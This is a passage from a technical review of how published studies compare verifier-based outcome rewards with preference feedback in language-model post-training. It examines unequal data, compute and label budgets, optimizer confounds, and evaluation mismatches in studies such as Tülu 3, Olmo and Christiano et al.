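Each of their arms sampled from its own current policy instead of a shared fixed pool. This makes the test of format less exact, but a fixed pool would turn both arms into offline training. Tang and colleagues saved everything an online run had generated, shuffled it and trained a new policy on it. On three of the four tasks, this did little better than ordinary offline training. For all but short runs, it is probably better to give both arms the same verifier and number of rollouts, and let each sample fresh answers.

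When rewards are numerical, converting them to comparisons also discards the size of each difference. *Preference Optimization for Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) turned the known quality of routes and schedules into error-free comparisons. Its method found better solutions than standard reinforcement learning on the numerical rewards. Pan, Lin and colleagues argue that numerical differences shrink as the policy improves, which weakens the updates, while comparisons aren't affected by scale. But they also changed the loss, so the gain can't be attributed to the use of comparisons alone.

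### Adding human error

People can then judge the same right–wrong pairs without seeing the reference answers. The experimenter trains on four sets of labels, each of which changes one thing:

| Labels | Change from the row above |
|---|---|
| Verdicts as scores | – |
| Verdicts as comparisons | Format |
| The same comparisons, with errors added at random | Random error |
| Human comparisons | Errors people share, and preferences unrelated to correctness |

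The random errors should be as frequent as human errors. If people choose the right answer 75.5% of the time, as in the earlier estimate, the experimenter flips 2,450 of 10,000 labels. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) similarly generates preferences from a known reward, with and without noise, and gives every learning method the same pairs.

Tied pairs, in which both solutions receive the same verdict, need a separate experimental arm because people can add information that the verdicts lack. They may see that one of two wrong solutions is nearly right, or that one of two correct solutions is clearer.

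The experiment can include another arm trained on shuffled verdicts. Any improvement in that arm must come from something other than information about correctness, such as practice with the answer format. When Kaufmann and colleagues shuffled response times in a similar control, their method lost its advantage.

### Crossing the signal with the optimizer

Researchers usually pair outcome rewards with GRPO and human preferences with DPO. *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes a controlled comparison of the two optimizers on grade-school maths, using the same four models for both. But the DPO models were trained on a separate set of 1,200 preference examples, so the training signal and the data changed along with the optimizer.

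In a two-by-two design, researchers train a model with each of the four combinations of two signals and two optimizers. *G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison for a 7-billion-parameter maths model. One of its optimizers, GOPO, ranks the answers in a group and gives them evenly spaced advantages, regardless of how far apart their rewards are. The learned reward came from a model that scores each step of a solution.

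| Average over seven maths benchmarks (%) | Verifier | Learned reward | Verifier's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.4 | 36.4 | +1.0 |
| GOPO | 36.0 | 37.1 | −1.1 |

The effect of the signal is the average of the two leads, −0.05 points. The effect of the optimizer, calculated the same way down the columns, is 0.35 points in GRPO's favour. The *interaction* is the difference between the two leads, 2.1 points, and measures how much the effect of the signal depends on the optimizer. The verifier did better with GRPO and the learned reward did better with GOPO, so an experimenter who had tested only one optimizer would have missed that the preferred signal changes with the other.

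The evidence for this reversal is weak because each combination had only one training run. If repeated runs had a standard deviation of one point (an assumed figure), the signal effect would have a standard error of 1 point and the interaction a standard error of 2. With n runs per combination, both errors shrink by a factor of √n, so measuring the interaction as precisely as the signal effect takes four times as many runs.

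The learned reward is also a poor substitute for human preferences between whole answers. GOPO may have scored lower with the verifier partly because its formula gives every answer a separate rank, even when the verdicts are the same. Pronesti and colleagues gave tied answers a shared rank in their method to avoid this kind of noise.

Lanchantin and colleagues also trained with both optimizers on both kinds of signal, but they used the verifier for maths and a reward model for chat. Their results show how the optimizers compare within each task, but we can't use them to separate the effect of the signal from that of the task. In the running example, a proper two-by-two design would require training a reward model on the 10,000 human comparisons and using its scores on the same maths problems, with both GRPO and online DPO.

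The design can include more factors, such as whether sampling is online or offline and whether each prompt gets two answers or more. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) lists these among the factors that published comparisons often mix together. Each extra two-way choice doubles the number of combinations.

### What to vary and what to report

Each method should be tested at several budgets, because both the leading method and the best settings can change as budgets grow. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) tested GRPO group sizes of 4, 8, 16 and 32 on 7-billion-parameter models. Models trained with groups of 32 learned the most from a given number of problems. At equal compute, small groups did better on low budgets and large groups on high ones. The best group size therefore depends on the size of the budget and on whether the experimenter matches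 problems or compute.

Each combination also needs several training runs with different random seeds. Lanchantin and colleagues calculate their standard errors from 50 sampled answers per test problem, which doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* bases its main results and its compute-matched curves on three training runs. Extra runs are cheap when labels are the main expense, because every run can use the same labels. In the running example, five runs of each combination in the two-by-two would cost about $190 even at 4 GPU-hours per run.

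For tuning, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, recommend reporting the score to expect from the best of n trial runs, for every n up to the number actually run. In one of their examples, a simple text classifier led when each method had fewer than 10 trials, and a neural network led with more. They estimate the expected best score as

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[V_n^*] = \sum_v v\,\big(\hat P(V \le v)^n - \hat P(V < v)^n\big)$$

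where V is the score of one trial and the probabilities come from the observed trials.

Suppose five trials score 60, 62, 63, 65 and 70. The formula gives 65.8 as the expected best of two, but averaging the better score over all ten pairs gives 66.3. The formula's estimate is lower because it allows the same trial to appear twice in a pair. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proves that the formula is biased and provides an unbiased alternative.

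Both arms should get the same number of attempts at each test problem, the same length limit and the same *temperature*, which controls how random the sampling is. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) reports all of these, along with the 32 random seeds it used to sample answers. An equal temperature can still favour one arm. In the main runs by Pronesti and colleagues, GRPO ended with less varied answers than GOPO, so a high temperature would probably hurt GOPO more. Testing at two temperatures would show whether the choice of temperature affects the comparison.

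Accuracy on new problems is close to what the outcome arm optimizes, and a human win rate is close to what the preference arm optimizes, so at least one test should measure something that neither arm trained on. For instance, experts could grade the reasoning in both arms' solutions.

Rewards from training can't be used to compare the methods' performance, because a learned reward can rise while accuracy falls. Pronesti and colleagues ran GRPO on the sum of the verifier's reward and the learned reward for three times the usual number of steps. The average learned reward rose from 0.65 to 0.91 and answers became 2.4 times as long, but accuracy fell from 76.4% to 74.8%.

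### The completed ledger

We can fill in the running example's missing entries using the wages, speeds and prices assumed earlier. The middle column shows an outcome arm with 2,000 problems instead of 2,400 and groups of 12 instead of 8.

| Resource (illustrative) | Outcome arm, original | Outcome arm, adjusted | Preference arm, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 2,400 answers | 2,000 answers | 10,000 comparisons |
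| Human hours | 400 | 333 | 333 |
| Sampled answers | 19,200 | 24,000 | 20,000 |
| Verifier calls | 19,200 | 24,000 | 0 |
| Gradient steps | 300 | 250 | 250, at 40 comparisons each |
| Operations (10¹⁸) | 1.23 | 1.54 | 1.60 |
| GPU-hours | 1.49 | 1.87 | 1.78 |
| Label cost | $15,600 | $13,000 | $13,000 |
| Compute cost | $3.58 | $4.48 | $4.27 |

The original arms closely match only in the number of sampled answers. The outcome arm uses 20% more human time and money, while the preference arm uses 30% more operations and 19% more GPU time.

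Removing 400 problems matches both human hours and dollars, because both kinds of annotator earn $39 an hour. The larger groups bring operations to within 4% and GPU-hours to within 5%. The number of sampled answers now differs by 20%, and the number of labels by a factor of five. For the reasons given earlier, neither the mismatch in verifier calls nor the match in gradient steps matters much.

The adjusted design suits the first three questions in the opening table reasonably well. For the other two, the team would have to measure drift and test scores during training. It would also have to list trial runs, which the table leaves out. But the design pairs verdicts with GRPO and human comparisons with offline DPO, so it compares complete pipelines and can't isolate the effect of the signal.

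### When a full match is impossible

One possible objection is that the adjusted arms match only because of convenient assumptions, and that real arms rarely will. Dodge and colleagues accept much of this, writing that there may be "no simple way" to make a comparison fair, partly because nobody can measure how much past experience shaped a familiar method's settings. Matching can also produce arms that no developer would use, such as GRPO with groups of two.

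Reporting every resource that each method used reduces the problem because readers can match the methods on the budget they care about. Kim and colleagues, for example, list the number of rollouts each method sampled next to the number it trained on, which shows that DAPO sampled twice as many as Pilot-Commit for the same amount of training. Such reporting used to be rare. When Dodge and colleagues checked 50 language-processing papers from 2018, only 10% gave the number of tuning trials.

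A ledger is much more useful when it comes with results at several budgets, because readers can recalculate costs but can't recover results that nobody measured. For example, if specialist reference answers cost $100 each, $13,000 buys 130 of them, and results from training on 2,000 problems don't show what a policy would learn from 130.

A single comparison with unequal budgets can still be informative. Dodge and colleagues argue that if the method with the smaller budget wins, giving it a larger budget wouldn't change the conclusion. If the method with the larger budget wins, the cause could be the method or the budget. This argument is reliable for tuning trials, because an extra trial can't lower the best score so far. It is less reliable for training data, since some of the models in Banerjee and colleagues' study got worse when trained on more AI-labelled comparisons.

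## Where has unequal data volume tilted published comparisons?

An Atari game's score can provide both kinds of feedback, because it shows how well an agent is playing and which of two clips went better. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on preferences between clips and compared their results with those of agents that received the score itself. The two groups received very different amounts of feedback.

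All the agents had recordings of an expert playing. The preference agents first imitated the expert, then played for 50 million steps while a program picked the higher-scoring clip from each of 6,800 pairs. A reward model trained on these comparisons scored every step of play. Each clip lasted 25 steps, or 1.7 seconds, so the comparisons covered at most 340,000 steps, less than 1% of each agent's experience. The other agents used the same learning algorithm but received the true score at every step, which is more detailed feedback than an outcome reward gives a language model.

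The last column of the table shows what happened as Ibarz and colleagues raised the number of comparisons from 1,133 to 6,800.

| Game | Trained on preferences | Trained on true score | Effect of more comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 | Better |
| Q*bert | 14,000 | 21,800 | Better |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 | Better |
| Beamrider | 4,100 | 5,170 | Better |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 | Better |
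| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 | No gain |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 | No clear trend |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 | No clear trend |
| Pong | 19 | 11 | Few needed |

Agents trained on the true score did better in seven of the nine games, and the imbalance in data helped them. Ibarz and colleagues acknowledge that the table "does not compare like with like". They suggest showing those agents the score on only 1% of steps, and state that the agents would then do very poorly. They don't report results for this test, so the size of the imbalance's effect is unknown.

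Their correction may also go too far. The preference agents have a reward model that fills in the missing 99% of the feedback, while agents that received the score on only 1% of steps would have no such substitute. A closer match would be to train a reward model on the true scores of the same 340,000 steps and use it to score the rest of play. Any remaining difference would come from the form of the feedback.

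More comparisons would probably have narrowed the gap in Hero, Q\*bert, Montezuma's Revenge and Beamrider. In Seaquest, where agents trained on the true score did about 25 times as well, Ibarz and colleagues found a different cause. They had hidden the end of each game from the preference agents and replaced it with a small penalty. The agent never learned to bring its submarine to the surface, because the extra time to shoot enemies outweighed the penalty. If the agents trained on the true score saw games end normally, this difference explains some of their lead.

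Other details favoured the preference agents. The program labelled every pair correctly, whereas hired annotators got 5% to 10% wrong, and agents trained on the annotators' labels did clearly worse in three games. The preference agents also received 1,000 automatic comparisons, not included in the count of 6,800, that each ranked an expert's clip above an agent's. Private Eye was one of the two games the preference agents won, but without these automatic comparisons, preference training left them worse at it than imitation alone.

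Preference feedback, however, would take more human time. At the 750 labels per hour that Ibarz and colleagues assume, a person would need about nine hours to make the 6,800 comparisons, while the game's score requires no labeling.

### A prompt count that leaves out preferences

In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar and colleagues train a model to write out its reasoning before it answers a chat prompt, and a reward model scores the answer. They report that Llama-3.1-8B, trained this way on only 7,000 prompts, outperforms Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta trained on more than 25 million examples. Both models learned partly from preferences, so this result doesn't compare outcome rewards with preference feedback. In a study that did, the same way of counting would make the preference arm look much better than it should.

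The claim covers two versions of the model. One was trained with reinforcement learning directly after pre-training, and the other was first trained to imitate about 6,000 answers written by Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Model | Average, three chat tests | Average, all seven tests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 10.1 | 30.8 |
| 7,560 prompts, no imitation | 15.6 | 28.7 |
| 7,560 prompts after imitation | 35.4 | 42.1 |

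With the prompts alone, the new model scores higher on the chat average but slightly lower on the overall average. The version that scores higher on both also used the Gemini answers.

The prompt count in Bhaskar and colleagues' headline comparison also leaves out the reward model's training data. They name the model, which they downloaded from the developer Skywork. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) lists 81,973 preference pairs for the original version. Skywork later removed 4,957 pairs that overlapped with a test of reward models, leaving 77,016 for the version that Bhaskar and colleagues used.

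| Who or what judged the pairs | Pairs |
|---|---|
| People | 13,930 |
| GPT-4 | 8,504 |
| ArmoRM, another reward model | 54,582 |
| Total | 77,016 |

The reward model was thus trained on about ten preference pairs for every prompt in the headline. People judged only 18% of these pairs, although Bhaskar and colleagues describe such reward models as trained on human preference data. For almost half of that 18%, people labelled prompts as harmful or harmless and answers as refusals or not, and a rule turned those labels into pairs.

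The 25 million examples also contributed to the new model, because Skywork built its reward model by further training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Under the rule for hidden labels, data that shaped both arms drops out of the comparison. That leaves the new model with the larger total, since it also depends on the 77,016 pairs. Nobody has measured how much the reward model gained from starting with the Instruct model, and one built on the plain base model might have worked nearly as well. The original claim is still useful to a team that can download the reward model for free and wants to know how many prompts to collect, but it doesn't show that 7,000 examples can replace 25 million.

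Other experiments in the same paper suggest that the reward model matters much more than the number of prompts. All the runs below start from the same Llama checkpoint.

| Prompts | Reward model | Average, three chat tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Skywork | 32.1 |
| 4,000 | Skywork | 33.8 |
| 8,000 | Skywork | 35.4 |
| 8,000 | ArmoRM | 14.8 |
| 8,000 | Skywork, second version | 39.0 |

Using four times as many prompts added 3.3 points, while replacing ArmoRM with the Skywork model added 20.6. Moving to the second version of the Skywork model added another 3.6 points. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports training that version on 26 million preference pairs, more than 300 times as many as the first, yet the rows for the two versions show the same prompt count.

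### Chat training against maths training

Bhaskar and colleagues also compare their four main models with four that other teams trained on mathematics. Across three chat tests and one creative writing test, their models' average scores range from 42.4 to 54.1, while the maths models' range from 8.2 to 37.4. They conclude that skills learned through RLVR don't carry over well to open-ended tasks.

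The two groups differ in their prompts, amount of data, kind of training and often their starting models. Three of the four maths models learned at least partly by imitating a stronger model's worked solutions, so their scores are weak evidence about outcome rewards. The paper's labels make clear that the tests favour the chat-trained models, but it's unclear from the table how much of the gap comes from the training signal.

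Bhaskar and colleagues report a much fairer test in an appendix. They started two runs from the same checkpoint, one on chat prompts with the reward model and the other on maths problems with a verifier. Both runs used the same settings and lasted 120 steps, or about 61,000 rollouts each. There were 7,144 chat prompts and 8,172 maths problems available, but at 64 prompts per step both runs used about the same number.

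| Training | MATH-500 (%) | AlpacaEval 2, a chat test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 18.8 | 29.7 |
| Chat prompts, reward model | 19.4 | 52.3 |
| Maths problems, verifier | 24.7 | 28.5 |
| Alternating between the two | 24.0 | 39.0 |

Each kind of training mainly improved results on the matching test. The maths run did not improve chat, so the original conclusion still holds in this more closely matched comparison. However, the runs differed in their prompts as well as their training signal. Scoring the maths problems with the reward model as well would help to separate the effects of the two.

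The data are not fully matched either. The reward model depends on 77,016 preference pairs, and the verifier on 8,172 reference answers. The maths run also benefited from selection, because Bhaskar and colleagues kept only problems with success rates between 20% and 80% over 16 attempts. This selection required at least 130,000 sampled answers for the kept problems alone, more than twice as many as training did.

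The paper's main experiment is better controlled. Bhaskar and colleagues paired every model that reasons before answering with one that doesn't, using the same prompts, reward model and optimizer. In the imitation stage, both learned from the same Gemini answers, with the reasoning removed for the non-reasoning model. With GRPO, the reasoning models led by 1.5 to 3.9 points on average across six pairs. Unequal data can't explain those leads, although the reasoning models did generate more tokens. Both models in each pair learned from preference feedback, so the experiment isolates the effect of reasoning and can't show whether outcome rewards or preference feedback works better.

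### Stages that follow one another

Open training recipes seem to offer a direct comparison because their developers publish scores after preference tuning and again after RLVR. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) reports scores at both stages for a 405-billion-parameter model that was first trained to imitate good answers.

| Test | After imitation | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
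| Average of nine tests | 76.3 | 79.0 | 80.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
| MATH | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| GSM8K | 93.6 | 94.2 | 95.5 |
| IFEval, a test of following precise instructions | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 |

Whether DPO or RLVR looks more effective depends on the choice of tests. DPO raised the average by 2.7 points and RLVR by 1.0, but AlpacaEval 2 accounts for about 80% of DPO's gain, and MATH for about 80% of RLVR's. Without AlpacaEval 2, DPO's average gain falls to 0.6 points, while RLVR's stays at 1.0.

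The stages also used different data. The RLVR datasets released with Tülu 3 target GSM8K, MATH and IFEval, three of the nine tests. The combined score on the other six fell slightly during RLVR. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) openly describes the same practice for an earlier Olmo model, which was trained on GSM8K, MATH and prompts with constraints "to improve these scores". This is a sensible way to build a model, but it favours RLVR on those tests if a reader compares the stages as rival methods.

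The order of training also matters. The MATH score fell by 3.5 points during DPO and then rose by 7.4 during RLVR, ending 3.9 points above its level after imitation. RLVR may have partly restored a skill that DPO had weakened, in which case it would have gained less if it had come directly after imitation. Measuring how much less would require a run in that order.

Lambert and colleagues present the stages as parts of one recipe and don't claim that either signal is better. They also built a second set of tests and did not look at its scores during development. This set includes a different maths test and new kinds of instructions, so comparing the stages on it would reduce the advantage from targeted data, though it wouldn't remove the effect of the stages' order.

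Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter reasoning model used nearly twice as many examples in its DPO stage as in its reinforcement-learning (RLVR) stage, but RLVR used far more GPU time. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) lists about 200,000 preference pairs for DPO and 105,000 prompts for RLVR.

Comparing the two stages also doesn't cleanly compare human preferences with verified outcomes. Most of the DPO pairs come from Delta Learning, which takes the preferred answer from a stronger model and the rejected one from a weaker model, so nobody judges each pair. The reinforcement-learning stage includes general chat, which has no simple right answer to check.

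*Olmo 3* compares RLVR runs started from the imitation checkpoint with runs started from the DPO checkpoint, and the runs that began with DPO consistently did better. Each starting point had its own filtered set of problems, so the training data weren't identical. Still, the result suggests that DPO prepares the model for RLVR, and some of the gain recorded during RLVR may depend on the earlier preference training.

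The Olmo team also trained models with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, skipping imitation and DPO. This removes the problem of training order for outcome rewards, but a fair comparison would also need a run that trained on preferences directly from the same base model, with the same prompts.

### Equal counts at unequal prices

Matching the number of examples can also tilt a comparison when one kind of example costs far more. In the RLTHF experiments, policies trained on human labels had a win rate 6.5 points higher than policies trained on GPT-4o's labels for the same dataset. The label counts were equal before filtering, but a human comparison costs roughly 70 to 130 times as much as an AI one at the prices Banerjee and colleagues used.

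Equal counts favour human labels here, because they give the human-label arm about a hundred times the money. Xu and colleagues clearly considered the expense, since they designed RLTHF to reduce human labelling. But a reader who saw only the win rates could easily conclude that human labels are better value.

Matching the two arms on money instead would give the AI arm about a hundred times as many labels. These might not close the gap, because extra AI labels soon stopped helping in the experiments by Banerjee and colleagues. The evidence therefore doesn't show that the human arm's lead is an artefact of the budget.

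Even within one dataset, the total number of pairs can hide differences in cost per pair. If each of the Skywork reward model's human-judged pairs had cost $1.30 and each AI-judged pair one cent, the human-judged pairs would make up 18% of the count and about 97% of the cost.

The total can also understate how much data the developers started with. Liu and colleagues describe their dataset of 80,000 pairs as much smaller than existing ones, including one with about 700,000, but their paper explains that they selected those pairs from about 378,000. The larger dataset is almost nine times the size of the final selection but less than twice the size of the original pool. In the largest part of that pool, each pair was itself the best and worst of five answers scored by ArmoRM. The final count is the right one for estimating the cost of training the reward model, but the cost of producing the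 data depends on the count before selection.

### Unequal sampling at test time

Even if two models had identical training budgets, an evaluation might give one of them more attempts at each test question. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time has a 94% chance of solving it at least once in eight independent attempts. Researchers call this measure *pass@8*. Readers can learn little about training by comparing one model's pass@8 with another model's single-attempt score.

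Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that such mismatches make some RLVR gains look larger than they are. They retested finished models with the same verifier, the same family of prompts and 32 separate attempts per problem, then averaged the single-attempt scores. Retesting corrects the measurement but leaves the training data unchanged.

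Of the 14 published scores compared, eight fell and six rose. The largest drop was on AIME 2024, a competition maths test, where Open-RS3's score fell by 15.76 points, from 46.70 to 30.94. On AMC 2023, the score of Nvidia's Nemotron-Research-Reasoning model rose by 6.41 points, from 79.29 to 85.70. The median change was a fall of 1.3 points.

Tu and colleagues warn that some original scores used a different measure or different sampling settings, and they treat the changes as evidence of "evaluation sensitivity", so a lower score on retesting doesn't prove that the original researchers exaggerated. Small tests also add noise. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises a single-attempt score by 3.3 points. Open-RS3's published score corresponds to 14 correct answers.

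Checking whether training helped requires running the starting model on the same test. The four models below were all trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which scored 31.15 on AIME 2024 in the re-runs.

| Model | Published score | Re-run score | Gain over starting model in re-runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | 46.70 | 30.94 | −0.2 |
| STILL-3 | 39.33 | 31.46 | +0.3 |
| DeepScaleR | 43.10 | 38.54 | +7.4 |
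| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning, version 1 | 48.13 | 45.62 | +14.5 |

On this test, the first two models showed no measurable gain, while the other two clearly improved. Matched testing can remove an apparent benefit of RLVR or confirm a large one. None of these comparisons includes a preference-trained model, so they can't show whether unequal sampling has favoured outcome rewards over preferences.

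Models can also differ in how many questions they answer. On a set of factual questions, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 unanswered, while a reasoning model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning left 63. On the questions both answered, their accuracy was almost the same, at 17.4% and 17.1%. Counting every unanswered question as wrong would make the second model look much more knowledgeable. Tu and colleagues therefore recommend reporting accuracy on shared questions alongside how many questions each model skipped.

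Finally, a model may have seen the test during pre-training. When Tu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 80% of each problem in MATH-500, it reached the right final answer 58% of the time, compared with 2.8% for a Llama model. On the newer AIME 2025, the Qwen model scored zero. The newer problems are harder, and the Llama model is weaker at maths, so these gaps don't measure memorization precisely. But they suggest that two arms with different base models could have seen very different amounts of relevant data, even if their post-training budgets matched exactly.

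## What difference remains when budgets are close to equal?

Before the Atari study by Ibarz and colleagues, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) tested the same idea by training agents on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Some agents received the true reward at every step, and the others learned from a reward model trained on comparisons of clips lasting one to two seconds. On the robot tasks, a program supplied 350, 700 or 1,400 comparisons by picking the clip with the higher true reward. In separate runs, people supplied 700 comparisons for each robot task and 5,500 for each game.

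| Task | Comparisons from a program | Comparisons from people |
|---|---|---|
| Robot tasks | Close to the true reward with 700, slightly better with 1,400 | Usually a little less effective than the program's, but better on one task, Ant |
| BeamRider, Pong | Matched or nearly matched the true reward | Mostly similar to the program's or slightly worse |
| Seaquest | Nearly matched it, but learned more slowly | Mostly similar or slightly worse |
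| Q\*bert | Nearly matched it, but learned more slowly | Never got past the first level |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | Improved, but never matched it | Mostly similar or slightly worse |
| Enduro | Learned with difficulty | Beat the true reward |

As in the later Atari study, all agents in a game used the same learning algorithm for 50 million steps but received very different amounts of reward information. The 5,500 human comparisons covered at most about 0.5% of those steps. Training on preferences also required up to five hours of human time and extra compute to train the reward model.

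On the robot tasks, training on 1,400 comparisons still did slightly better than training on the true reward. The comparisons can't have carried more information than the true reward, because the program computed every comparison from it. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was "slightly better shaped", meaning that it gave credit for any behaviour that usually leads to high reward, so the agent got useful feedback sooner. Exploration may also explain the difference, because the robots that learned from the reward model got a bonus for varied behaviour, which the paper describes only for the preference arm.

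Human feedback won for a different reason: people added knowledge of the task that the true reward lacked or expressed less well. In Ant, the instructions told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. In Enduro, a driving game, an agent rarely overtakes another car by chance, but people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. Each result with human feedback comes from a single run, however.

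The budgets are much closer to equal in a smaller experiment from the same paper. Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model on each clip's true total reward instead of on comparisons, and kept the number of labels the same. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that they were hard to predict. On Atari, where the researchers reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither format was consistently better. Comparisons probably wouldn't have the advantage they had on the robot tasks over right-or-wrong verdicts, because verdicts have only two values.

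### Maths with a verifier, chat with a reward model

Lanchantin and colleagues ran the same family of optimizers on two tasks. For maths, they used a verifier and a pool of about 257,000 problems with known answers. For chat, they used 1,000 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations and an existing reward model, Athene-RM-8B, without collecting any human judgments. The chat runs lasted 1,500 steps of 32 prompts, or about 48 passes over the same 1,000 prompts.

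One measure of chat quality was Arena-Hard, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. Offline DPO raised the score from 27.8 to 38.2, online DPO to 50.4, and GRPO to 54.3. With a different judge, online DPO scored higher than GRPO, 62.8 to 59.1. As in maths, sampling fresh answers during training mattered more than the choice between online DPO and GRPO.

They then tested online DPO models on both tasks:

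| Training | Math500 (%) | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 27.8 |
| Maths only | 58.7 | 34.9 |
| Chat only | 35.0 | 50.4 |
| Chat, then maths | 54.7 | 62.3 |
| Maths, then chat | 33.3 | 61.2 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 57.1 |

Maths training raised the chat score by 7 points, while chat training lowered maths accuracy by 12. The two runs also differed in their prompts, the number of prompts, the batch size and the length limit (2,048 tokens for maths and 1,024 for chat), so these results don't establish that outcome rewards carry over to other tasks while preference feedback doesn't. The loss in maths could come from the kind of responses the reward model scores highly or from long training on a different kind of writing.

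The combined runs had larger budgets, with up to 15,000 steps, ten times as many as the chat-only run. The model that trained on maths and then chat also saw 100,000 chat prompts instead of 1,000, which could explain its higher Arena-Hard score. The gain from chat followed by maths is harder to explain this way, because the second stage raised Arena-Hard from 50.4 to 62.3 without any chat prompts. Lanchantin and colleagues suspect that chat tests contain enough maths and coding questions for a correctness signal to improve scores. They also chose the final checkpoint partly by its score from the chat reward model, so the reward model still had some influence during the maths stage.

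### The same maths problems, scored in two ways

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) come closest to changing only the reward signal. They trained each of three models twice on the same 5,000 maths problems, in the same order. One run used a verifier, and the other used a reward model that never saw the reference answers. Both used PPO with identical settings and sampled one answer per problem on each of 15 passes. After dropping incomplete batches, each run had 61,440 rollouts and the same number of scoring calls.

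The maths scores below are averages over four tests (MATH500, OlympiadBench, Minerva Math and AIME), and the chat scores are from Arena-Hard.

| Model | Maths: start | Maths: verifier | Maths: reward model | Chat: start | Chat: verifier | Chat: reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 38.4 | 45.8 | 44.5 | 26.5 | 64.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 37.9 | 48.0 | 47.5 | 45.6 | 69.0 | 74.7 |
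| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 20.5 | 22.5 | 24.1 | 26.0 | 27.2 | 31.4 |

Training with the verifier gave higher maths scores on two models and training with the reward model did so on the third, with an average difference of less than 0.1 points. In chat, training with the reward model gave higher scores on all three, by 1.6 to 5.7 points. Yin and colleagues repeated only one of their other training configurations with a second random seed, and its maths average changed by 0.8 points. Most of the maths differences in the table are therefore about as large as ordinary variation between runs.

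The two methods used nearly equal compute but depended on very different amounts of labeled data. For the 4-billion-parameter model, training took about 21 GPU-hours with the verifier and 24 with the reward model. The verifier relied on 5,000 reference answers, while the reward model came from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, whose training used 26 million preference pairs judged by a mix of humans and AI. The experiment therefore shows that a good existing reward model can replace a verifier on these problems. It doesn't show that preference feedback needs as little human work.

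These maths tests may also not distinguish the signals well. Yin and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model with the reward model on chat prompts, only 4.4% of which concerned maths, and its maths average reached 45.7, as high as after training on maths with a verifier. If almost any reasonable reward raises the score by about 7 points, much of the gain may come from something the model learns in every run, such as finishing an answer cleanly. On Arena-Hard, the untrained model hit the length limit on a quarter of its answers, compared with about 3% or fewer for the trained models.

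Yin and colleagues argue that the models learned to reason better, because reasoning errors on MATH500 fell from 26.6% to about 20% while formatting errors were rare throughout. But they counted endlessly repeated text and restated problems as reasoning errors, so their analysis can't rule out the simpler explanation. They didn't run an arm with shuffled rewards, which could have ruled it out.

Another of their comparisons shows that a single run can mislead. They trained on an equal mixture of maths and chat prompts, using the reward model for chat in both arms and changing only the reward for maths. The verifier arm averaged 46.4 on maths and the reward-model arm 45.5, but a second run of the reward-model arm matched the verifier arm's 46.4. On AlpacaEval 2, another chat test, the verifier arm scored 46.5, lower than both reward-model runs (52.5 and 54.0).

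Chat training also affected math scores differently in two studies. Yin and colleagues' Llama model gained 3.6 points on MATH500, while Lanchantin and colleagues' lost 12.4. Both teams started from instruction-tuned Llama models and used a reward model for chat, so preference feedback doesn't always cause such a loss. The difference could come from the teams' different reward models or optimizers, or from Lanchantin and colleagues repeating a much smaller set of prompts many more times.

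### When the verifier makes more mistakes

The near tie in maths depends on having problems that a program can check reliably. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 maths problems, with eight rollouts per problem and up to 20 passes. They compared a rule-based verifier, a reward model and a hybrid of the two. The reward model was trained on whether answers were correct, so it is closer to a learned verifier than to preference feedback.

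| Training problems | Verifier | Reward model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 58.3 | 56.4 | 62.0 |
| Hard to check | 47.4 | 55.1 | 56.8 |

The scores are averages over four maths tests, on which the model scored 48.2 before reinforcement learning. The verifier was slightly better on problems that were easy to check, but on the others it did not improve the model. Rule-based checkers often reject correct answers written in an unexpected form. On a separate set of hard-to-check problems, two versions of such a checker accepted only 68% and 39% of the correct answers, though they accepted almost no wrong ones.

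Part of the drop may have occurred because the hard-to-check problems are also harder to solve. Tao and colleagues found them by generating solutions and keeping problems whose solutions failed the check, and some of those solutions were probably just wrong. With a second model, the verifier's score fell by only 3 points between the two sets, compared with 11 here.

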